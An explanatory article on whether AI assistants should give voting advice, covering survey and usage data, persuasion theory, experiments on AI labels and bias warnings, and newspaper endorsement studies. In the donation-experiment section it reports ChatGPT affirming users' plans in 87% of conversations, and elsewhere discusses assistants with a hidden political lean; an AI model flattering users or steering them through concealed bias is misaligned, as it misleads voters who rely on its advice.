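# Should AI Assistants Give Voting Advice? Chatbot Persuasion, Endorsement Effects and the Rules They Justify

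## What voting advice is and who asks AI for it

Voting advice is any answer that helps a person choose between candidates, parties or sides of a ballot measure. Newspapers, parties, unions and friends have long given it. Since the mid-2000s voters have also had voting advice applications (VAAs), websites that compare a user's answers to policy questions with party positions and rank the parties. People now also ask for voting advice from AI assistants, chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude that reply in ordinary language. The companies behind the best-known assistants mostly instruct them not to pick a candidate. Whether that instruction is right depends partly on how the advice affects voters and partly on what one considers good advice.

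### Four answers to one question

Before California's 2026 primary, Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles County, photographed a ballot listing dozens of local contests, gave Claude the picture and asked, "So, who do I vote for here?" A New York Times story that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes the conversation. Claude declined at first. Taylor then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with strategic voting, and Claude gave her voter guides and a description of each race. In the mayoral race, she wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt, from reaching the two-candidate general election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a City Council member.

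Claude's first reply was a refusal to say whom to vote for. But in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, a study of Gemini as an adviser to German voters, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) report that the models they tried would usually recommend a party when pressed. A refusal that is followed by a recommendation later in the same conversation is called a "leaky refusal". Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) traces the term to researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good.

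Rikki Powers, a Democrat in Baltimore, asked Claude for bullet points on each candidate on the Maryland primary ballot. This is a request for balanced presentation, in which the assistant describes every serious option with equal care and doesn't pick a winner. Equal care is difficult when the public record is uneven. In an exchange printed in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), ChatGPT could list several immigration positions for Senator Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia but found much less for her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson. ChatGPT wrote that it had left the gap open rather than fill it with generic Democratic positions. A voter comparing the two entries would therefore still learn less about Anderson than about Capito.

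In a conditional match, the assistant names the option that best fits the user's stated priorities. The advice on the mayor's race was of this kind. Taylor's stated priority was keeping Pratt out, so the assistant recommended Bass. Chris Johnson, a registered Republican in Atlanta who leans libertarian, asked ChatGPT for a match on a single criterion: which candidate in the Georgia primary was the most libertarian. ChatGPT resisted, but after Johnson told it to go by voting history, it suggested Brad Raffensperger for governor.

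For policy views, political scientists have an exact version of this idea. They call the closeness of a party's positions to a voter's "congruence", and Atkinson and Saproza compute it as

congruence with party *j* = −Σ *wᵢ* · |*xᵢ* − *zᵢⱼ*|

where *xᵢ* is the voter's position on issue *i*, *zᵢⱼ* is the party's position on it, and *wᵢ* is how much the issue matters to the voter. Perfect agreement scores zero and every disagreement pulls the score below zero, further if the voter cares about the issue. Their data cover taxes and spending, immigration, and climate, with positions from 1 to 11 and importance from 1 to 5.

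An invented example shows how the weights can change the match. A voter stands at 8, 4 and 3 on the three issues and rates their importance 2, 5 and 3. Party A stands at 6, 5 and 3, and scores −(2×2 + 5×1 + 3×0) = −9. Party B stands at 8, 7 and 4, and scores −(2×0 + 5×3 + 3×1) = −18, so A is the match. If the voter keeps the same positions but rates taxes, the first issue, 5 and the other two 1 each, A scores −11 and B scores −4, so B becomes the match. A conditional match is therefore only as good as the assistant's knowledge of the user's priorities and the parties' positions.

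An endorsement is a recommendation based on the adviser's own judgement, whatever the voter's priorities, as when a newspaper backs a candidate. If Claude had told Taylor to choose Bass because Bass would make the better mayor, that would have been an endorsement, and a conservative with the same ballot should have received the same recommendation. With a conditional match, the conservative should often receive a different one. The two can look identical in a single transcript because both end with a candidate's name.

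Voting advice does not include facts about how, when and where to vote. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating questions about parties, candidates and issues separately from "simpler questions" about procedure. A question about a registration deadline has one correct answer, which an election office publishes, so withholding it does not protect anyone's independence. An assistant can refuse every request for a recommendation and still give full procedural help.

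A candidate's position on rent control is a fact, but telling it to someone filling in a ballot is also voting advice, because it helps that person choose. Much of the disagreement about how many people ask AI for voting advice is about whether to count questions about facts like this.

### How many people ask

In surveys, roughly a tenth to a quarter of adults say they turn to chatbots for political help, depending on the question's wording. The best figure from just after an election comes from Britain, where Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, surveyed a representative sample of 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Before the vote, 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had used a chatbot for current affairs or political issues. When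 asked separately where they had got political information over the previous four weeks, 9% named chatbots and 54% named television.

Before the 2025 Dutch election, the university consortium AlgoSoc asked 1,220 people how likely they were to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. One in ten said they were likely to, and another 13% said perhaps, according to AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025). AlgoSoc extrapolates this to 1.8 million citizens, which is too high because it is a tenth of the whole Dutch population, including children.

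American surveys show heavier general use but more reluctance to use chatbots in deciding how to vote. Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information* (2025) reports that in September 2025, 53% of adults never used large language models to inform themselves about politics, while 24% did so at least once a week. In a March 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, reported in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 37% were comfortable using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for and 63% were not. In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 people, weighted to match registered voters, 15% thought it likely that they would use a chatbot to learn about candidates that year, according to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026).

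Age makes a large difference wherever the pollsters broke it out.

| Survey | What respondents reported | All | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2025 (AlgoSoc) | Likely to ask AI for election advice | 10% | 17% (18–34) | 6% (55 and over) |
| US, March 2026 (Verasight) | Comfortable with AI help in choosing a candidate | 37% | 48% (30–49) | 22% (65 and over) |
| US, May 2026 (*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*) | Likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% | 21% (under 35) | 8% (over 65) |

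The May poll gives some reason to doubt its write-up's argument that 15% is enough to decide a close election. People who had not yet chosen a party for Congress were the most open to persuasion, but only 9% of them expected to use a chatbot, compared with 15% of Democratic and 17% of Republican voters. However, many voters may read AI answers without seeking them out, because 62% of respondents expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, and Google often places an AI-written summary above its results.

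Company records give much smaller numbers. Anthropic analysed 250,000 US conversations with Claude from 21 to 27 September 2026, about six weeks before the midterm elections. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% of the conversations were about politics, broadly defined, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01%, equivalent to 25 conversations, asked Claude whom or what to vote for. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) adds that 0.01% was the upper end of Anthropic's 95% confidence interval, so the true share may be lower.

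*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), an independent analysis of other Anthropic data from the newsletter Free Systems, reached a similar result. It covers April and May 2026 and counts only conversations whose main subject was politics. These made up about 0.5% of US conversations, roughly the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of them ended in advice or a recommendation, or about 0.015% of all US conversations. The pattern extends beyond Claude. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) classified 4.30 million public conversations with ChatGPT and other models from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them. Users mostly wanted information, drafting or help with documents.

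### Why both sets of numbers can be right

Unlike the surveys, which count people, the company records count conversations. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day about recipes, code and job applications may ask about an election once a year, and that request is only one of hundreds they add to the records.

If a typical user has 20 conversations a week (an illustrative figure, not a measured one) and 0.51% of conversations concern elections or voting, there is about one such conversation per ten users each week. That is already the same order of magnitude as the survey figures. Requests for a pick are much rarer. At 0.01% of conversations, about one user in 500 asks for a pick in a given week, and a little over 1% do so over six weeks if the rate stays constant.

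On Election Day, though, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If requests for advice on whom to vote for rose in proportion, Election Day alone would add roughly one user in 350 to those who asked. Even then, the total would be a few percent of users at most, well short of the 10 to 15% in the surveys. The surveys probably found more because their questions were broader, since "learn about candidates" includes much that Anthropic would not count as asking whom to vote for.

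Claude's users are also a small and probably unusual part of the electorate. In Pew Research Center figures reported by Gizmodo in June 2026, 44% of US adults used ChatGPT, 24% used Gemini and 6% used Claude. That 6% is about 16 million people, and if one in 500 of them asks for voting advice in a given week, that is about 32,000 people. If ChatGPT's users asked at the same rate, more than 200,000 of them would ask each week.

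Most people who asked Claude about the midterms wanted information, but Anthropic found that users were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding when it came to judicial races and ballot measures. Voters have little else to go on in these contests, and a few votes can settle the result, so a national average of 0.01% is a poor guide to a race for county judge.

### The measures

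Most of the evidence on how advice affects voters comes from randomised experiments. Researchers randomly assign people to receive a message or not, or to receive different versions of it, and then compare the groups. Because random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, a later difference between them can be attributed to the message.

After their British survey, Luettgau and colleagues had 1,147 people research political topics with either a chatbot or an ordinary search engine. Agreement with progressive statements rose by the same amount in both groups. Without the search-engine group for comparison, the rise would have looked like the effect of a left-leaning chatbot. Knowledge of true and false claims also improved equally in both groups.

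In experiments with chatbots, people often rate their support for a candidate on a scale from 0 to 100 points. An effect of 4 points means that average support rose from, say, 40 to 44, and a person who moves from 40 to 44 probably still votes for the other candidate.

Election studies usually report results in percentage points of the vote. If 2 voters in every 100 switch from B to A, A's share rises by 2 percentage points and A's lead over B by 4. Scale points can't be converted to percentage points at a fixed rate, because the number of votes a shift changes depends on how many voters started near the middle of the scale.

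The persuasion rate corrects for the fact that nobody can win over a person who already agrees. It is the share of people reached by a message, and not already in agreement, who change their choice because of it:

persuasion rate = (support among those reached − support in the comparison group) ÷ (1 − support in the comparison group)

If 60% of the comparison group back a measure and 62% of those who saw the message do, the persuasion rate is 0.02 ÷ 0.40, or 5%. If 90% already backed the measure, the same 2-point gain would be a rate of 20%.

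An auditor sends prepared questions to deployed chatbots and records the answers, as the Dutch Data Protection Authority did before the 2025 election. Such an audit can establish that a chatbot names one party too often, but not that any voter followed its advice.

### Two questions to keep apart

Experiments and election results can show how far advice moves votes, but whether moving them is good or bad is a question of value that the size of the effect does not settle. Two chatbots could have the same persuasion rate, each changing the choice of 2 users in 100, when one correctly tells people that another party is closer to them on the issues they care about most and the other tells them a false story about a candidate.

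Researchers who study voting advice often use congruence to connect the two questions, counting a move as an improvement if it brings voters closer to a party that shares their views. This is reasonable but incomplete, because Atkinson and Saproza themselves say that voters have reasons well beyond the three issues in their data. Honesty and competence are two obvious ones. Taylor's reason was tactical, which a formula based on policy distance doesn't take into account.

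Judging chatbot voting advice also requires comparing it with what voters would do without it. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University who studies AI persuasion, told the Times that this alternative matters because most voters are unlikely to spend hours in the county clerk's office researching their options. Powers spent about 20 hours on research before the previous election and one hour this time. The chatbot replaced a good deal of reading for someone like Powers, but none for a voter who would otherwise have guessed at the judges or left them blank.

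## Why voters follow recommendations: theory and experiments

Voters who guess in judicial elections are not necessarily careless. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, argued that for most citizens, studying politics in order to vote well isn't worth the effort. The gain is the benefit to the voter of having the better candidate in office, multiplied by the chance that their vote decides the election. To use invented figures, suppose the better governor is worth $10,000 to a voter and the chance of casting the deciding vote is one in a million. Knowing for certain which candidate is better is then worth one cent. A single vote is more likely to decide a small local race, but Downs pointed out that less may be at stake there.

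He concluded that it is sensible for most people to rely on the political information that reaches them anyway, through small talk, the car radio or a newspaper at the barber's. He allowed for exceptions, such as people who enjoy politics, expect a very close result or want to influence other voters. Society loses from this, because everyone benefits from an informed electorate but hardly anyone benefits noticeably from informing themselves.

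The one-cent figure assumes that voters care only about their own benefit. If the better governor is worth $100 to each of 10 million residents, the total benefit is $1 billion, and a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election is worth $1,000 to a voter who counts everyone's benefit equally. That would justify a few evenings of reading, but if an adviser could supply in one hour the same answer that takes ten hours of reading, even a public-spirited voter has reason to look for advice.

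In Downs's theory, even free information burdens voters because it takes time to digest. An AI assistant reduces that burden as well as the burden of searching. But Downs also saw that uninformed voters are open to influence, because persuaders can sway an uncertain voter without saying anything false, by passing on only the facts that help their side. Voters who haven't done the reading will struggle to notice what is missing, and have to judge the adviser instead.

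### When trusting an adviser is rational

In a 1998 book, the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins worked out when a voter should believe an adviser. *The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004), a presentation of the book's models, describes a voter who must choose between two options and a speaker who calls one of them "better" or "worse". In the model, a speaker who knows the answer tells the truth if they share the voter's interests and lies if their interests are opposed. Lupia proves that the voter can rationally believe the speaker only if the voter thinks there is some chance that the speaker knows the answer and a more than even chance that the two of them want the same outcome.

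A simplified case shows why. Let the voter start with no idea which option is better, and let a speaker who knows nothing say "better" half the time. The probability that the advice is correct is then

P(correct) = ½ + *k*(*c* − ½)

If the speaker knows nothing, or is as likely to oppose the voter's interests as to share them, the advice is no more accurate than a coin toss. If the speaker has an 80% chance of knowing which option is better for the voter (*k* = 0.8) and a 75% chance of sharing the voter's interests (*c* = 0.75), the advice is correct 70% of the time.

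Outside forces can make up for a speaker's doubtful motives. Lupia lists penalties for lying, verification, and visible effort or expense required to speak. If a fact-checker replaces the speaker's statement with the truth half the time, the voter receives correct advice 75% of the time, even when the speaker is equally likely to share or oppose the voter's interests.

Lupia and McCubbins tested the model by paying people a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. An adviser told them "heads" or "tails", and hidden die rolls determined whether the adviser had seen the coin and whether the adviser earned money when they were right or when they were wrong. In some trials the researchers added penalties for lying or a chance of verification, and the model predicted that people would follow a doubtful adviser only in those trials. Lupia reports that people chose well in a range of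 these settings without knowing the details.

A telephone experiment with 1,464 people tested the model on a political question. Interviewers told most of them that a talk show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending money on new prisons, and then asked for their own view. Lupia concludes that the host's influence depended on how much respondents thought he knew and how often they thought they agreed with him, and that ideology mattered only through those two beliefs. The experimenters assigned the host and his position at random but not the respondents' opinion of him, so people who trusted Limbaugh may have differed from the rest in other ways.

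A recommendation can persuade voters and still lead them to choose badly. Lupia calls voters competent if they make the choice they would have made with more information. That requires correct beliefs about the adviser, because a voter who overrates an adviser will follow bad advice as readily as good advice.

AI assistants do best on knowledge, at least in contests that the press has covered. They have less information about thinly covered races, but their prose can be just as fluent, so users can't easily tell how far to lower their estimate of *k*. ChatGPT's answer in the NPR exchange included a useful caveat that it had found little on Rachel Fetty Anderson's immigration positions, which lets the user discount the comparison.

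Shared interests are harder to establish. An assistant pays no taxes and belongs to no party, but its training may have left it with a political lean, and the company behind it has its own interests. It also advises both progressives and conservatives, who want opposite things, so giving everyone the same recommendation would fail the test of shared interests for many of them. A conditional match does better because it starts from the user's priorities.

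AI assistants face weak penalties for misleading users. A union that misleads its members about a candidate can lose their trust in public, whereas an assistant gives its advice in private, and few users ever learn that a different vote would have suited them better. The company may face lawsuits or bad press, but only if somebody notices a pattern. Users can verify some claims, such as how a senator voted, by following a link, but no link can confirm that the senator is the right choice. A group that spends money on an endorsement shows that it cares about the result, but users learn nothing from an assistant's effort, because it will produce a recommendation for any contest at almost no cost.

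### What a biased adviser can tell a voter

Calvert, in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), showed that voters should sometimes prefer a biased adviser to a neutral one. When an adviser recommends an option against their known bias, the recommendation is strong evidence and can stop the listener from making a large mistake. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers that a neutral adviser would not reveal.

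Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the size of the effect:

new odds that A is better = old odds × (how often the adviser says this when A is better ÷ how often the adviser says it when B is better)

A hypothetical neutral adviser recommends the better candidate 70% of the time, whether that is A or B. A hypothetical biased adviser recommends A 95% of the time when A is better and 80% of the time when B is better. The table gives the probability that A is better after each recommendation, for an undecided voter and for one who already leans towards A.

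| Advice | Voter who starts at 50% for A | Voter who starts at 75% for A |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral adviser backs A | 70% | 88% |
| Neutral adviser backs B | 30% | 56% |
| Biased adviser backs A | 54% | 78% |
| Biased adviser backs B | 20% | 43% |

The biased adviser's support for A raises an undecided voter's confidence in A only from 50% to 54%, because the adviser would probably have supported A either way. Support for B raises the voter's confidence in B to 80%, which is more than the neutral adviser could achieve. But the biased adviser supports B in only one case in eight and is right just 57.5% of the time overall, so an undecided voter should still prefer the neutral adviser.

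The ranking is reversed for the voter who leans towards A. If the neutral adviser recommends B, A is still 56% likely to be the better candidate, so this voter stays with A. The biased adviser's recommendation for B does change the vote. This voter picks the better candidate 75% of the time by voting on the initial lean alone, and 76% of the time by following the biased adviser.

Biased advisers usually back the side voters expect, so a recommendation is usually more persuasive to an undecided voter when the adviser has a reputation for neutrality. Voters seem to treat newspapers in roughly this way. Chiang and Knight found that endorsements carry less weight when they fit a paper's known leaning, according to Brown University (2011).

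However, voters respond to how neutral they think the adviser is. A voter who mistakes the biased adviser for the neutral one becomes 70% confident in A, when the evidence supports only 54%. An assistant with a hidden bias would lead many users into the same error, always in the same direction.

### Credible sources and party cues

Experiments on source credibility go back to *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951). Hovland and Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article argued that an atomic-powered submarine was feasible. Some students read that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had written it, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, a net 23% of readers moved towards the article's position when they trusted the source, compared with about 7% when they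 did not. Readers learned the facts equally well whether or not they trusted the source.

Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, because agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen. The usual explanation is that people remember an argument but stop connecting it with its source. If that applies to voting advice, a warning about the adviser may protect someone who votes the same day much more than someone who votes a month later.

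A party label can outweigh the content of a policy. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen asked liberal and conservative students to judge a welfare programme that was either generous or strict. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party supported the programme, they followed their own party, even if that meant liberals backed the strict version and conservatives the generous one. The students denied that the label had influenced them but believed it would influence other people.

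Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, found the same tendency in the wider public. Donald Trump had at various times taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, so for ten policies they randomly told some respondents that he supported the liberal position and others that he supported the conservative one. Many Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told he held, and those who knew least about politics were among the most likely to do so.

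Neither experiment shows that partisans ignore arguments. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, 2023) tested whether they do, using 4,531 Americans, 24 policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view to the message. The leader's position often moved people more than the message did, but the message had about the same effect whether or not people were told that position, as if they added the two influences together.

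Following a party can also be rational by Lupia and McCubbins's standard, because a party usually knows more about a bill than the voter does and shares many of the voter's aims. The experiments can't distinguish this kind of reliance from plain loyalty. Either way, their results make balanced presentation harder. An assistant may describe two candidates' policies with equal care and then briefly mention which party or politician supports each, and that mention will influence many readers more than the rest of the answer.

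### Does it matter that the source is an AI?

The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, partly in the hope that readers will think more critically about it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested labels on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers randomly attributed the message to an "expert AI model", to a human "policy expert" or to nobody. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the messages in June 2024, using evidence and expert endorsement to persuade (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper).

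Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. Messages with the AI label moved people 1.04 points less than those with the human label, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it.

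The interval still includes a penalty of almost 3 points for the AI label relative to a human expert, about three-tenths of the average shift of 9.74 points. Older participants reacted against the AI label by about 3 points. The label was also flattering because it called the model an expert, and the researchers deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views. The average shift is a before-and-after change, with no control group that read nothing, so it may overstate how persuasive the messages were, though this doesn't affect the comparison between labels.

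Other studies have found that people respond less favorably to messages labeled as AI-written, often when asked to rate the source or the text. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment in which people who learned that AI had written the advice rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. In another experiment, readers judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI rather than by a human. Gallegos and colleagues measured attitudes directly because, they note, such ratings don't reliably track how much a message changes people's minds.

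The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that Ji and Zhang found an "AI-written" label weakened corrections of health misinformation, though strong arguments partly offset this. The largest summary of the evidence is Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. They found AI and human communicators equally able to change attitudes and behaviour, with AI weaker only at changing what people said they intended to do, according to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*

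Labels have a clearer effect on pictures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labeling AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims they implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This is probably because a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, whereas readers can weigh an argument regardless of who wrote it. Voting advice is mostly argument, and people who open a chatbot already know they are talking to an AI, so an "AI-generated" label would give them no new information.

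### Warning people about bias

A warning that an assistant leans towards one party tells users something new, and the Bayesian example implies that it should weaken the assistant's influence. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Every participant held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1 and instructed to be truthful, then tried to talk them out of that belief over three rounds of conversation.

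Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups:

- a control group saw no information about bias;
- a second group read that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to correct them, with no direction given;
- a third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed;
- a fourth group read the same warning, plus true facts about political donations and remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a photograph of him beside a politician from that party.

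In the control group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, so that warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The warning about training data alone reduced persuasion by 23%. The general warning had no detectable effect. In the control group, 34.4% completely reversed their opinion, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning.

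That pattern fits the theory. A listener told "this system favours your opponents" knows which way to correct, unlike one told only "this system may be biased". Notices that a chatbot can make mistakes resemble the second warning, which failed.

The warning may have reduced persuasion by somewhat more than 28%. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who had just expressed a mistaken belief, and some of them would probably have given a milder answer the second time without any conversation. If so, ChatGPT caused only part of the 1.20 drop, and the 0.34 lost to the warning is a larger share of that part.

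In one respect, people did not behave as Calvert's model predicts. If a Republican who supports rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left, ChatGPT's arguments against rent control should be more convincing, because they go against its supposed bias. But the warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the person's mistaken belief matched their party's line. The transcripts suggest that this was because people were defending their side. Those who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, rather than tuning out or dismissing the assistant.

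The experiment tested corrections of economic beliefs, not recommendations of candidates, and it measured opinions right after one conversation. Even so, it shows how much of an assistant's influence can depend on its reputation. Most people in the control group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. If politicians' attacks on "woke" AI or news about executives' donations change that, the same advice will probably persuade fewer people, and those who stop listening may belong mostly to one party.

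### Following AI advice on pensions and donations

Outside politics, researchers can compare AI advice with people's later financial choices. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven investment products. Participants then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, chosen at random, and could revise their own. The aggressive portfolio put 30% into one very risky fund, and the conservative one put 5% into it. A bonus depended on how the participant's final portfolio performed in a simulation.

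People's final choices reflected about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%). Four in five participants revised their portfolios, and nearly all of those moved towards the advice, typically about halfway. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference. The advice changed how much risk people took without improving the return they could expect for that risk, so they followed it whether or not it made them better off. Some resisted out of misplaced confidence, as 27% believed that their original portfolio beat the AI's on both risk and return, but only 3% were right.

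Voters can't move a third of the way towards a recommendation, as savers can, because they each have only one vote. Partial influence of this kind would therefore mostly change the votes of people who were nearly undecided.

Advice had no detectable effect in an experiment on charitable giving. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, offered participants a £97 lottery prize, which they could split between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and the others didn't discuss it with anyone. The sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

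Participants rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, and as more rational and convincing. Yet participants gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences in the amounts given was statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out an effect of a few pounds.

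The content of the advice probably explains much of the contrast with the pension experiment. When the researchers asked ChatGPT the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. ChatGPT had fitted its suggestions to the person it was talking to, and it affirmed the user's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The pension savers, by contrast, saw a fixed portfolio that took no account of their first choice, so following it could change that choice.

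This matters for conditional matches because an assistant that adapts to what a user says may be applying that person's priorities, or may just be agreeing with a choice the person has already half made. Users are badly placed to tell which, since participants in the donation experiment rated advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative. Because the assistant adapts, its answer to a bare question about a candidate may also differ from what it tells a voter after ten minutes of conversation.

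Stated trust is a poor measure of influence and can err in either direction. The donors trusted ChatGPT more than people but gave no differently, while Cohen's students followed their party and denied it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the strongest warning cut persuasion by more than a quarter but lowered general trust in chatbots by only 0.10 standard deviations. People's prior trust in AI also did not predict how much the warning affected them. Verasight's finding that 63% of Americans would be uncomfortable using a chatbot to choose a candidate is therefore some evidence about who will ask for advice, but little evidence about how advice will affect the people who get it.

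## What real endorsements have done in elections

Before The New York Times endorsed Al Gore for president in 2000, 75% of its readers already supported him. At The Dallas Morning News, which endorsed George W. Bush, only 35% of readers supported Gore. These figures come from *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008), the working paper behind their 2011 article on endorsements. They show why a reader who voted as their newspaper advised was not necessarily persuaded by the endorsement. Many readers already agreed with it, because people choose newspapers that share their politics and newspapers have reason to please their existing readers.

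To measure an endorsement's influence, researchers need a change that voters did not choose, such as a newspaper switching sides or an editorial appearing on a particular date. Such changes are rare because most papers back the same party for decades, so even a very persuasive paper's influence may go undetected.

### Newspapers that switched sides

On the second day of Britain's 1997 election campaign, The Sun endorsed Tony Blair's Labour Party on its front page. It was the country's best-selling daily and had until then stridently supported the Conservatives. The Daily Star, The Independent and the Financial Times, none of which had backed Labour in 1992, also endorsed the party. Ladd and Lenz (2009), in *Exploiting a Rare Communication Shift to Document the Persuasive Power*, used a survey in which the same people had been interviewed repeatedly since 1992. Of the 1,593 voters in their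 analysis, 211 were reading one of the four papers before the switch. Because nobody expected the endorsements, these readers cannot have chosen their paper for that reason.

Labour's share of the vote rose from 38.9% to 58.3% among those readers and from 32.2% to 43.0% among everyone else, so the readers' rise was 8.6 percentage points larger. That difference amounts to about 18 people in a group of 211. Its standard error is 3 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 14 points.

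Readers of the four papers were more working class than other voters and knew less about politics, which might have made them more likely to change their vote. Ladd and Lenz therefore also compared readers with non-readers who resembled them in past vote, party loyalty and other respects. The estimated effect was between 10 and 14 points, depending on the method. It was higher, between 13 and 26 points, for the 102 people who had said in every earlier interview that they read one of the papers, but those estimates had standard errors of up to 11 points.

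Two checks make it less likely that these readers would have moved to Labour anyway. In 1996 they were 6.6 points more likely than others to favour Labour, the same gap as in 1992, so they had not begun to drift before the endorsements. And 120 people who had stopped reading one of the papers by 1996 showed no extra movement to Labour. Readers could still have shifted between the 1996 interview and the campaign, but Ladd and Lenz consider this unlikely because the Conservative government had already been deeply unpopular for years.

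The estimate combines the effect of The Sun's endorsement with that of weeks of friendly coverage, and the survey cannot separate the two. The newspaper praised Blair's leadership throughout the campaign and filled its election-day front page with his photograph and the headline "IT MUST BE YOU". An experiment by Gerber, Karlan and Bergan, which Knight and Chiang describe, suggests that coverage alone can have a large effect. In that experiment, subscriptions to The Washington Post raised support for the Democrat in Virginia's 2005 election for governor by eight points.

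The Sun's endorsement also suggests that persuasive advice can serve the adviser's own interests. According to accounts cited by Ladd and Lenz, the paper's owner, Rupert Murdoch, switched its support to Labour partly because Blair had offered moderate policies on Europe and friendly regulation. Ladd and Lenz estimate that the paper supplied between 8% and 20% of Labour's lead of 3.9 million votes, so Labour would have won without it.

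### Expected and unexpected endorsements

Knight and Chiang took advantage of the fact that American newspapers endorse on different dates. Their data came from a large survey that interviewed hundreds of people a day during the 2000 and 2004 presidential campaigns and asked which newspaper they read. They compared readers of the same paper interviewed before and after its endorsement. Because both groups had chosen that paper, its usual appeal to liberals or conservatives can't explain a difference between them. The sample included 32,014 readers, but the survey interviewed only 12% of them after the endorsement.

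On average, an endorsement raised support for the chosen candidate by 1.1 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Knight and Chiang then estimated how likely each paper had been to back each candidate, given its owner and its readers' preferences. If readers allow for bias, as the theory of biased advisers says they should, an unlikely endorsement should move them more. Their model makes the effect depend on this probability:

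shift in support = 0.029 × φ(*z*) ÷ *P*

*P* is the probability that the paper would endorse that candidate, *z* is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *P* of the area to its right, and φ(*z*) is the height of the curve there. The Denver Post had a 35% chance of endorsing Gore, which makes φ(*z*) 0.37 and the shift 0.029 × 0.37 ÷ 0.35, or 3.1 points. The New York Times had a 90% chance of endorsing him, which gives a shift of about half a point.

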